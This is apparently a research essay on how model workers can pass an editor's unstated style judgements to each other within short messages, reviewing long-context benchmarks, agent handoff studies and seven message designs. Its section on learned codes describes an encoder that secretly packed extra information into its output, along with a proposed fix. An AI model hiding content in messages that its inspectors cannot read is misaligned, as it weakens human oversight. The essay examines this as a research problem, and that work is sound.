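Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG's synthetic tasks from collections of labelled text that researchers normally use to test whether a model can learn a task from a few examples. They hid the labels, told the model in a sentence what the categories were, and had it classify the entries itself, so OOLONG tests learning from examples less than it appears to.

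They also kept the classification easy by removing any entry that two fairly weak models both misclassified. When they gave the models the correct labels, scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The models mostly failed at finding the relevant entries and adding them up. Some ran out of space while reasoning, and others did not attempt the task. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the tasks, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

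A high score therefore shows that a system can apply a familiar judgement thousands of times and keep count. It gives almost no evidence about whether the system could learn to recognize a magazine's style. To test this, researchers could modify the benchmark by marking half the entries according to one editor's taste and having the system mark the rest.

Bertsch and colleagues also included harder tasks, based on transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. These are closer to a long review, because players may discuss an event for many turns or revise it later, so it is less clear where to cut the text. GPT-5 did 16 to 18 points worse when it had to look up individual remarks with a search tool, in at most five steps, than when it read one or two whole transcripts. Access to all the text didn't help enough if the system couldn't tell which remarks to look up or how they fitted together.

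Zhang and colleagues found that models could learn from examples how to split up a task. GPT-5 split OOLONG tasks better, and scored higher, when its instructions included complete examples of earlier runs, even runs on unrelated tasks. They also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model's runs, and the small model's scores on four kinds of task improved by a median of 28.3%.

Wei Dai worried that splitting up requests is itself a skill people learn from experience. Models can learn some of this skill from examples, but they have done so by reading whole runs or through training that changed the model itself, and neither is like opening one stored example at a time.

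### Replications and rivals in 2026

Later researchers found that storing the text can worsen results when the text is short enough for the model to read directly. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that recursive models often did worse than the plain model on inputs under 131,000 tokens.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found a larger drop with Kimi K2, an open model that was already good at reading long lists. On OOLONG lists of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the whole text, 60.0 with stored text and helpers, and 55.0 with another level of helpers. The scores come from a single run of 20 questions, and some of the wrong answers were formatting errors, in which Kimi K2 returned a line of code instead of the number the code would have printed.

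Wang also reports that another open model, DeepSeek V3.2, improved from 0 to 42.1. This isn't good evidence for the method, because Wang found that the model had already found the answers but scored 0 for writing long explanations in the wrong format.

One of DeepSeek's mistakes came in a task to find invented "magic numbers" hidden in a long text. With two levels of helpers, it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had lost track of the stored text and drew on its training instead. A model looking for a magazine's style in an editor's stored examples could similarly fall back on general ideas about good writing, and this would be much harder to notice.

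Some way of storing the text is clearly useful for very long inputs, but it doesn't have to be a recursive language model. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists scores that Cao and colleagues measured on inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored higher than a recursive language model in those tests. *LCM* (2026) has results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Without such a system, the same model scored below 20 on the longest inputs. The researchers used different sets of OOLONG tasks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

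| Source | Model | Whole text | Recursive model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | GPT-5 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Wang | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | not tested |
| *LCM* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | not tested | 70.3 |

About a third of the input lengths in the second row are too long for GPT-5 to read at once, which lowers the score for the whole text.

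Whether helpers report in code or prose also matters. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents that shared notes in ordinary language did worse on OOLONG than a recursive model because the notes were unreliable for exact counting and filtering. This is a reason to keep marks and counts in variables.

### Short references or the full record

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which several models work together, each using tools. A lead agent splits up a research question and starts several subagents to search in parallel. Subagents can save their work outside the conversation and send the lead agent "lightweight references" to it. This avoids a "game of telephone" in which each agent retells what the last one found. Anthropic says this method works particularly well for reports, code and charts.

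The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. The references may have contributed little to this gain, since multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

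References also don't help if a subagent misunderstands its job. Early versions of the lead agent sent short requests such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to send written instructions with a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries.

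The day before Anthropic's post, Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents need much more than this. In Yan's example, two subagents have to build a copy of Flappy Bird. One mistakenly makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match. Sending the original request to both might prevent the mistake, but they could still choose different visual styles, because each makes decisions that the other can't see. Yan therefore advised developers to share the full record of what each agent has done, and to use a single agent by default. For tasks too long for this, Yan suggested having another model compress the record, but warned that this was hard to get right.

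Anthropic and Cognition were partly describing different work. In Anthropic's example, agents list the board members of different companies, and each can do this without knowing how the others did it. In Cognition's example, separate agents make the bird and the background for a game, and the two have to look as if one person drew them. Writing in a house style is more like making the bird, because a writer makes many small choices without stating them, and a reference to the finished article doesn't explain those choices.

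Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised this advice in *Multi-Agents*, saying that several agents can work well together if only one of them makes changes. Cognition now has one agent review another's code, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer does best if it hasn't seen any of the coding agent's earlier work, partly because it has less to read and partly because it questions things that the coding agent took for granted. But when an agent asks a stronger model for advice, Cognition sends a copy of its full record, since an agent that can't handle a task may not know which parts of the record matter.

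So Cognition uses both extremes, depending on what the receiving agent already knows. A reviewer can recognize a logic error in code it has never seen before, but it needs to have been shown the house style to recognize a breach of it. Neither company published a test comparing agents on the same task with references and with the full record.

### Taking over unfinished work

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, though without references to stored text. They had GPT-5.4 take over 739 invented tasks that another model had begun, such as changing a customer's order. They tested three kinds of handoff, kept to the same length. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 42.8% of the tasks with a prose summary, 44.7% with the most recent part of the record, and 52.1% with an organized list of facts, decisions and remaining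 work. With the full record, it did so on 57.9%.

Of the records tested, the full one gave the best results, but GPT-5.4 did much better when the researchers told it the correct state of the task directly, meeting every requirement in 85.3% of cases. Even with all the evidence, the model often failed to work out that state itself.

In another part of the study, models had to identify the lines of code relevant to a problem. The organized lists kept 93.0% of the relevant file names that the earlier model had come across, while the most recent part of the record kept 12.6%. A file name is a kind of pointer, so this suggests that a short, well-organized note can preserve most of the pointers a later worker might need. Locating the right lines was still hard, although GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229, where 1 is perfect.

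A full record can be less useful to a different model. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a cheaper model solved 60.6% of a set of programming tasks by itself, and a more expensive one solved 78.8%. When the expensive model took over partway through with the full record, it solved 69.3% and cost more than twice as much as when it did the whole task alone. With Claude models, a summary written by the first model worked better and cost less than the full record, even when the record came with a notice that a different model had done the earlier work. The second model also inherited the edited files, so it didn't depend on the summary alone.

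These tasks mostly involve passing on facts, decisions and finished work. None of them requires an agent to infer a new concept from cases and then pass it on.

### Working out a rule and passing it on

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with notes shorter than Ought's 400 characters. It used 56 small text games with hidden rules and invented words, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps give the dial settings in a code the player has to work out, and after pressing the first button, the player has only three moves to finish. Each attempt had a different starting position, so the next player could use a rule but not a list of winning moves.

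In the basic version, each of eight agents played one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. Each agent had seen only the previous note and its own attempt when it wrote. Liu compared this with three alternatives. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average progress in attempts five to eight on the ten games where short notes did the most harm.

| What the player had from earlier attempts | Progress, out of 5 |
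|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the record of every attempt | 3.47 |
| The record of every attempt | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every attempt | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played throughout. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Across all 56 games the effect was smaller, with scores of 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 with notes written from the full record, and 4.41 for a single agent that remembered everything.

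The rules fit in 300 characters. Every game came with a note of that length stating all of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.96 across the 56 games when it could read these notes. Liu's explanation is that early players left out clues they couldn't interpret, so later players couldn't compare those clues with their own. Two other results support this. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations. Asking for a careful list of what was confirmed, ruled out or still open made almost no difference at the original length.

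Summaries of an editor's examples could lose clues in the same way. Letting the writer reopen old examples remedies this and also gets around Raz's theorem. A tree of workers would keep a pointer to every marked sentence and rewrite the style notes from those sentences, never from the previous notes.

Liu's games are easier than house style in one important way, because somebody had already written all their rules in 300 characters. The players could also try things and see the results, while workers with a fixed collection of sentences can't ask the editor about a new sentence.

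The loss also depended on how long a rule took to work out. In games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts when it remembered everything, it lost only 0.03 points by passing notes. In games it solved after the fourth attempt or never, it lost an average of 1.01 points. Weaker models lost most in games that the stronger models found easy. A better model can therefore pass on more, but it will still lose rules that take many cases to work out, and an editor's sense of style may have taken thousands of cases to develop.

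## Message designs that could carry examples

An editor who has learned from thousands of cases can fit only a few of them into a 400-character message, so the message's design matters. Seven designs are easiest to compare on the single task of telling a worker which sentences the editor finds awkward.

Real editing is one source of examples. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 trained writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by language models. Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of the writers' 8,035 changes. One participant, a magazine editor, wrote in an email that "amplified" is better than "seemed to amplify" unless there is some doubt about what happened. This point takes up about 430 characters in the email, slightly more than a workspace holds.

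Suppose this editor has marked 1,000 sentences "awk" or "fine" and stored them behind pointers. The editor notices dozens of faults besides "seemed to" and can't explain most of them. A worker who has never read the magazine has to mark the sentence "The hall appeared to grow colder." The editor would mark it "awk", because the hall simply grew colder. The question "New: The hall appeared to grow colder. Awk or fine?" takes 51 characters and the reply up to four, which leaves 345 for the message.

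### A rule with cases on both sides

The editor could send the rule, a sentence that breaks it, a corrected version and an exception:

> "Seemed to" is unnecessary when nothing is in doubt. For example, "The noise amplified her fear" is better than "The noise seemed to amplify her fear." An exception is "He seemed to be asleep, but he was listening," where "seemed to" is fine.

The rule is 183 characters long. The editor writes it once, and each new sentence then takes one call to a worker. The rule doesn't include "appeared to", but most workers would probably see that the phrase has the same fault.

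People choose examples like these without being told to. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach simple rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", using only examples. The teachers often took a string that fitted the rule and changed it slightly so that it no longer did, such as by shortening 12345 to 1234. Other people could often guess the rule from a few well-chosen strings.

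An accidental pattern in the examples misled some learners. They thought the five digits had to be in increasing order, as they are in 12345. The editor's pair could mislead workers in the same way, for instance by making them suspect the word "amplify". Teachers also mislabeled 6.6% of their strings. At that rate, about 18% of messages with three cases would contain at least one wrong mark, though a professional editor would probably make fewer mistakes.

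It also helps to tell the worker that the editor picked the cases deliberately. Ouyang and Frank describe an earlier experiment in which people had to find the edges of a rectangle from helpful points and did worse when told that the points were random. Adding "Chosen cases:" to the message would take 13 characters.

In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), participants rated near misses the most helpful way to see the limits of a concept, both for family relationships and for arches. These ratings don't measure how much participants learned.

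A written rule works best when it is clear. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) gave a language model the guidelines that people had used to mark diseases in text. The model's score on a strict measure of accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.70 on the category with the clearest requirements.

The cases also have to match the rule. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, then moved every definition to a different category name. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, scored at most 0.025 on the new scheme when its examples still had the old labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when they matched the new definitions. An editor's stated rule may not quite fit the editor's own marks, and a model like this would mostly follow the marks.

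The main weakness of this design is that each message covers only one fault. The editor would need 50 messages to cover 50 faults, and workers might have to check each new sentence against all of them. For faults that the editor can correct but not explain, the message could leave out the rule and the exception. The awkward sentence and its corrected version take 78 characters together, so four such pairs would fit in one message.

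### Cases that the receiver chooses

An index lets the worker decide which stored cases to read:

> #1: 1,000 sentences marked by the editor. Index: #2 seemed/appeared (41), #3 began/started (36), #4 repeated words (88), #5 loose modifiers (52), #6 jokes (64), #7 other (719).

The message is 176 characters long, which leaves 169 for opening about three short cases. The worker sees "appeared" in the new sentence, opens #2 and finds sentences with the same fault. Each new sentence takes one call, but someone has to build the index first, which could take 1,000 calls if workers sort one sentence at a time.

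Mishra and colleagues provide good evidence that the choice of examples matters. They used a search program to find the labelled texts most similar to each new one. With three of these as examples, Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.404 to 0.549 on sentences from party platforms and from 0.548 to 0.744 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Adding more examples raised the party platform score only to 0.551 with eight and the Pakistan score only to 0.774 with 20. Randomly chosen examples made the models less accurate in all 12 comparisons.

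The party-platform sentences were typically 17 words long, so three of them would just about fit in the editor's message. Two texts on the same political subject often belong in the same category, so similarity is easy to use there. But a program that searched by subject would match the cold hall with other cold rooms, whatever their style. In the sample index, the faults that nobody could name are all under "other", where the worker most needs help finding the right case.

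With a comparison question, the worker doesn't have to choose any cases. The message includes the new sentence and two stored ones, without their marks:

> New: The hall appeared to grow colder. A: The noise seemed to amplify her fear. B: He appeared to nod, but it was too dark to tell. Is New written more like A or B?

This takes 184 characters, including the question. The worker replies with one letter, and the software copies that sentence's mark. The editor marked A "awk" and B "fine". A worker who looks for the same word will choose B and get the wrong mark, while a worker who notices the unnecessary hedge will choose A.

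A tournament of such questions among all 1,000 sentences would take 999 calls. If the index first narrowed the search to the 41 sentences under "seemed/appeared", the tournament would take 40. The two designs therefore work better together, as long as the right case is among those 41.

Copying the labels of similar cases, once the software has found them, can produce most of the improvement. Mishra and colleagues gave each new text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. This produced 75% of the improvement on party platforms and 93% on the reports of violence.

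People also seem to find comparing easier than rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants judged computer-generated gestures either by rating them or by choosing the better of two. Agreement was low with both methods, at 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but choosing was about six seconds faster per page. According to *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), linguists use a similar method to check published judgements of sentences, asking people to choose between two sentences that differ very slightly.

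Some theory also favours comparisons, but it concerns questions to the editor. In *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017), a learner can ask for a case's mark or which of two cases is closer to the boundary. Under certain assumptions, when the rule separates cases with a straight boundary, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Without these assumptions, the learner may have to ask about nearly every case. An editor might well be able to say which of two sentences is more awkward, but a worker new to the magazine can't.

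### More context and missing reasons

The exception in the first message makes sense because it includes "but he was listening". If the editor had stored only the first few words, the worker could ask for the text around them:

> Fine: "He seemed to be asleep." Reply "wider" for up to 100 more characters on each side.

This takes 89 characters. If the worker replies "wider", the software shows a 117-character passage:

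> She waited until his breathing slowed. He seemed to be asleep. She reached for the keys, and his hand closed on hers.

The worker can now see why the editor kept "seemed". The whole exchange takes 211 characters, and the software can answer the request without involving the editor.

Letting workers widen a short extract could have prevented some of the mistakes in Ought's film-review trial, where a slightly longer quotation would have corrected a false impression. But a worker who finds the short extract convincing has no reason to widen it. This design is still only a proposal. In the nearest evidence, Parrish and colleagues' readers did better with extracts they could click to see in the original text, but that experiment can't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the extracts.

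Sometimes the worker needs to know that something is missing. Suppose another participant argues that the sentence about the hall is fine, and the editor replies in ordinary words:

> The claim is that this is fine because the editor passed "He appeared to nod, but it was too dark to tell." The rebuttal is that the dark was a reason to doubt the nod, whereas there is no reason here to doubt the cold.

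The two statements total 187 characters, including 97 for the rebuttal. As in Ought's film-review trial, no quotation could show what is missing.

Each disputed sentence takes at least two messages and a call to a judge. Ought suggested treating each rebuttal as a claim with its own supporting quotes and its own rebuttal, which would add calls. In debates about hidden stories, free explanations let honest debaters say what was wrong, but also gave dishonest ones a chance to persuade. For house style, the bigger problem is that an editor who only knows that a sentence sounds wrong can't write the rebuttal.

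### A trial round

In the designs so far, the editor has to guess what the worker will misunderstand. A trial round can reveal it. The editor first sends three cases:

> Mark each awk or fine. 1: The rain seemed to lash the roof. 2: She seemed to like him, but I never asked. 3: The crowd began to cheer, then stopped.

The worker replies, "1 awk, 2 fine, 3 awk." The editor then sends a correction:

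> 3 is fine. They stopped, so "began" tells us something.

The three messages take 148, 21 and 55 characters, or 224 in total. The worker had extended the rule about "seemed to" to cover "began to", and the editor might never have thought to rule that out. It was a reasonable guess, because in one of the paragraphs that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected, a writer changed "began to drift" to "drifted".

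The correction is useful because it responds to what this worker believes. But three cases may not reveal the misunderstanding that matters, and the editor has to be available to correct each new worker, whereas the editor could send all of them the same rule.

Corrections can teach more than marks alone. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) analyses a learner who asks for the mark on one case and also receives the closest case with a different mark. One such answer is enough to find an editor's limit on ornateness among 1,000 sentences, while marks alone would take about ten questions. The learner and the editor have to agree on what "closest" means, but they may not agree on this for house style.

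The best test with people is a small one, Gröner and Chiou's *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). It analysed 30 people, who each revised ten summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for either children or busy managers. For some participants, the model was given the original and edited versions of their last five summaries. For others, it kept a written list of their preferences and updated it after each edit. For a third group, it wrote summaries without using their edits.

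Only the written list led to summaries that needed less editing by the end. But that group had just eight people, who all seem to have mainly cut sentences and rephrased little. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the people who finished the study, mostly for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged. In one case, the model correctly wrote that the user had shortened the summary significantly but didn't record its length before or after the edit, so later summaries did not get shorter. This is a good reason to store a correction with the case that prompted it.

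### Codes that only a model can read

A message could also be in a code that a model has learned. Here is an invented example:

> K7 Q2 Z9 M4 B1 X8 T3 R6

A 23-character code that means nothing to a person might represent a large set of examples to a model trained to read it.

Christiano proposed a way to train such codes without anyone having to understand them. In the simplest version:

1. An encoder turns a picture into a code of limited size, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture.
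2. A person compares the two pictures and judges how good the reconstruction is.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to get better judgements, so the code can drop details that the person doesn't expect to need.

A person can also teach a model to work on the codes directly. Suppose the task is to change a winter scene to summer. The person turns a code z into a picture with the decoder D, changes the picture using their own method F, and encodes the result with the encoder E. This gives E(F(D(z))), an example of the code the model should produce from z. The person can also judge the model's attempts by comparing the decoded pictures.

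For larger content, Christiano would start with pieces of English that take five seconds to read and link them with pointers. A linked message could contain up to 1,000 pieces, nearly the editor's whole collection. A trained encoder would compress it into one symbol of a richer language, then compress messages made of those symbols in the same way. A symbol from the second round could unpack into a million pieces of English. The person would use helper models from the previous round to judge such large reconstructions. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

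The idea suits an editor who can't explain the rules, because the editor would only have to say whether a reconstructed sentence was awkward in the same way as the original. Arbital's *Learning representations* lists two problems with asking people for feedback on a learned representation: the feedback is very expensive, and people have to understand the representation. The editor could judge reconstructions without understanding the representation, but the feedback would still be expensive. If training needed 100,000 judgements at ten seconds each, the editor would spend about 280 hours on them.

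The code may also contain information nobody asked for. In a toy experiment in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, an encoder had to represent the first of two digits in a recognizable way, but it also encoded the second digit in small variations of the first. The proposed fix is to train several separate encoder and decoder pairs, then train a new encoder with a randomly chosen decoder each time. That makes it harder for the encoder to rely on a scheme that only one decoder can decode.

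No experiment has tried Christiano's proposal on house style, but there is evidence that a model can learn more from training than from being shown a few examples. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), models had to choose the better of two pieces of writing. GPT-4o was right 40.9% of the time with no examples and 54.3% with five, and further examples didn't help. A much smaller model reached 74.3% after training on the original and edited versions of 1,000 paragraphs.

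Much of that difference came from comparisons between human and machine writing. When people had written both texts, GPT-4o with five examples and the trained model were each right 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o without examples. Five examples therefore worked as well as training on the pairs that are most like an editor's work. However, whole paragraphs would not fit in a 400-character message.

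Training can also capture an author's voice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with creative-writing degrees often came to prefer GPT-4o's text after the model was trained on everything an author had written. GPT-4o tended to write safe and rather polite text when it was given only instructions and examples.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that write what they learn from examples into a smaller model by editing its weights, so that it can do a task without seeing the examples. They matched ordinary training on 16 examples when they could also draw on prior knowledge of the task. When they could use only the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon lost about five percentage points and GPT-6 Astra about twelve. They would have little prior knowledge of a magazine's private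 style.

### Comparing the designs

The lengths below are for the sample messages. The calls are for marking one new sentence, unless the table says otherwise.

| Design | What it carries | Characters | Messages and calls | How it fails | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and cases | One stated fault, its limits and an exception | 183 | One reusable message, one call | Covers one fault, and cases can suggest the wrong rule | Experimental, on simpler concepts |
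| Pointer and index | A way to reach any stored case | 176, plus the cases opened | One reusable message, one call, up to 1,000 calls to build the index | Unnamed faults are hard to find | Experimental for models with automatic search |
| Comparison question | Two cases at a time | 184, including the question | 999 calls for all cases, 40 within one index group | Workers compare the wrong feature | Theoretical, with some related experiments |
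| Extract that widens | The context of one case | 89, or 211 after widening | One message, one call, one request per widening | Workers don't know they need more | Proposed |
| Rebuttal in own words | A missing reason | 187, including the claim | Two messages, one call | The sender can't explain the fault, or misleads the judge | Proposed, with mixed evidence from debates |
| Trial round | A correction of an actual misunderstanding | 224 | Three messages per worker, then one call | Too few cases to reveal the misunderstanding | Theoretical, with one weak human experiment |
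| Learned code | Possibly a whole collection | 23, invented | Many judgements in training, then one call to a model | People can't read it, and it can hide content | Proposed, with related experiments on training |

### Workers who remember their corrections

The trial round seems to conflict with factored cognition, in which other people should be able to check a step by looking at the same screen. A worker who has marked three sentences and received a correction may have formed a vague impression of the editor's taste, which an inspector can't see. After 50 rounds, the worker would be something like an apprentice, whose knowledge is as hard to inspect as the editor's.

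In one design, a worker marks three cases, an editor corrects the marks, and a second worker reads the whole exchange before marking a new sentence. The corrections stay in the workspace, so anyone can later read what the second worker read.

Ought planned to handle follow-up questions similarly. It treated a worker's state as the state of the workspace, so a new person could answer a follow-up from what the workspace contained. Ought accepted that this would lose whatever the first person had in mind, and relied on the workspace containing enough for different people to reach a similar understanding.

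One 224-character exchange leaves only 121 of the 345 characters, so a second full exchange won't fit. The workspace could instead keep just the cases that workers got wrong, with the correct marks. "Fine: The crowd began to cheer, then stopped." takes 45 characters, so seven corrections of that length would fit in the 345. Others could go behind pointers.

Another option is to combine corrections into rules. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) has a model decide whether each new case supports, supplements, corrects or extends an existing rule. The model then looks for cases where the rule would fail and narrows the rule. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a model labels a trial set, compares its labels with the correct ones and revises the written guidelines. People can read and check such rules. But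 Liu's game players lost clues when they rewrote notes from earlier notes, so the original cases should stay available too.

The reply works only if the record contains what the first worker learned. If the first worker marks new sentences better than someone who has only read the record, some of the knowledge is still in that worker's head. The experimenters would then have to choose between better answers and steps that others can check. The learned code has a worse version of this problem, because an inspector has to trust the decoder to read the record.

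### An experiment to decide between the designs

A fair test would use one editor's taste throughout, because editors disagree. Chakrabarty and colleagues had three writers edit the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they changed overlapped with an average precision of 0.57, where 1 would mean full agreement. Language models given 2, 5 or 25 examples of problem passages reached at most 0.46, and 25 examples worked no better than 5.

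The same collection might supply the examples. One writer edited 125 paragraphs, more than any other. At the average rate of 7.6 changes per paragraph, that is about 950 changes, of which perhaps 270 were for awkward phrasing. Researchers could label the sentences with those changes "awk" and add an equal number that the writer left alone, labeled "fine". They could store 500 of these sentences and set 40 aside as new cases. The writer should mark the 40 again without seeing the earlier marks, because workers can't be expected to match the writer's marks more often than the writer does on a second try.

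The senders would be people who learn the editor's taste by reading the 500 marked sentences. Researchers would randomly assign senders and receivers to one of the six designs that people can read. Each design would need several senders so that one unusually good sender didn't skew the result. The learned code would need a separate trial with models as receivers.

Each workspace would hold at most 400 characters, and all the workers in a design could together read at most 4,000 characters per new sentence. The second limit would prevent a tournament from winning just by using hundreds of calls. Under that limit, 17 workers could each receive the rule and vote, while the comparison question could be used in a tournament among 22 stored sentences. Senders would also have a fixed amount of time to prepare reusable messages and indexes.

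Two more groups would show how well each design worked. One would mark the new sentences with no message at all, and the other would read all 500 stored sentences first. The main result would be the share of the difference that a design recovers:

(accuracy with the design − accuracy with no message) / (accuracy after reading everything − accuracy with no message)

If people are right 55% of the time with no message, 76% with a given message design and 85% after reading everything, the design recovers 21 of the 30 percentage points gained by reading everything, or 70%. If reading everything doesn't help, the workers haven't learned the concept from the examples, and the experiment can't show which message carries it best.

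To distinguish 70% accuracy from 80% four times out of five, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions for each design. Eight separate teams each marking all 40 sentences would make 320 decisions. Decisions about the same sentence aren't fully independent, so the number needed is probably higher. Six designs give 15 pairs to compare, and researchers should choose the most important ones in advance.

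In Ought's film-review trial, judges sometimes saw several steps of the same argument, which could have given them extra context. Ought tried to avoid this when scheduling work, asked participants whether it had happened, and excluded the affected judgements. It recommended giving judges the same amount of text at every step and settling more of the analysis before collecting data.

In the trial-round group, the corrected worker would mark half of the new sentences, and a fresh worker who had read only the record would mark the other half. Any difference in accuracy would measure how much the corrected worker had learned that wasn't in the record.

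One last group would receive a written rule of any length, with no examples. If they did as well as the people who had read all 500 sentences, the senders could put the concept into words, and the researchers would need a concept that is harder to describe to test whether short messages can carry knowledge held in examples.
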